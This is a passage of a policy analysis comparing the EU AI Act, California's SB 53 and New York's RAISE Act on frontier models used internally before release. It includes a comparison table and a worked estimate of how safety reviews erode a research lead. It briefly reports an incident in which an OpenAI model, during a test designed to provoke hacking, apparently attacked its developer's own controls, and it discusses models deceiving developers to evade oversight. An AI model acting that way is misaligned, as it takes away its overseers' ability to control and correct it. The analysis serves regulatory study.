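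The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. It must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer has to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

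New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in 2025 that would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Both laws require developers to have a plan that covers internal use.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
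|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for the strictest duties | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Internal use before any release | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

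The hypothetical models Cascade and Lotus, at 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, are above the European threshold but below the American ones.

It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and this attack caused neither. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking but not an attack on OpenAI's own controls, so lawyers could argue either side.

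SB 53 and RAISE mostly require developers to describe what they do. A developer that wrote an honest but weak plan and followed it would comply. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model or using one internally. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties.

### How internal rules bring back the handicap objection

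Unlike a market-access rule, a rule on internal use can't put the same burden on foreign and domestic developers. SB 53 is not limited to Californian companies, but California has no practical way to check a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no staff, customers or assets in the state, so the burden falls mainly on American developers.

President Trump used the race argument against such laws in December 2025, when he signed an order telling federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The order said that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. That claim is weak against SB 53, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write a plan and send a summary every few months, and neither task has to delay its research.

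The argument is stronger against a rule that would have prevented the July attack by requiring developers to secure and review each new model before using it. Suppose a Californian developer leads a Chinese one by six months, and both make progress twice as fast with AI's help as without it. If reviews leave the Californian developer without that help for three months each year, it makes as much progress in a year as it would in 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 months without AI, while its rival makes 24 months' worth. The rival makes up the three-month difference in a month and a half, so the lead shrinks by that much each year and would last four years.

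More generally, if AI multiplies the speed of research by *s* and reviews take away that help for *d* months a year, the lead shrinks each year by

*d* × (1 − 1/*s*)

months. With the same reviews and a tenfold speed-up, the lead would shrink by 2.7 months a year and last a little over two years. The cost of reviewing internal models therefore rises as AI does more of the research, which is also when an uncontrolled internal model would be most dangerous. Both figures assume that the rival has no accidents of its own and learns nothing from the leader.

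The EU could reduce the handicap by requiring any developer that wants to sell an advanced model in Europe to first show that it also contains and monitors its unreleased models. This rule would bind OpenAI and a Chinese competitor equally if both wanted European customers, and it would remove the dispute about Article 2. It would require outside evaluators with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, because a laboratory's own account is not enough when the laboratory may not know what its agents are doing.

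The US government would probably object to European inspections of research in California even more strongly than it does to European product rules. The condition also wouldn't affect Sberbank, an army or a thief. Chip controls can at least slow development that no market rule covers, but US controls don't require anyone to make a model safe.
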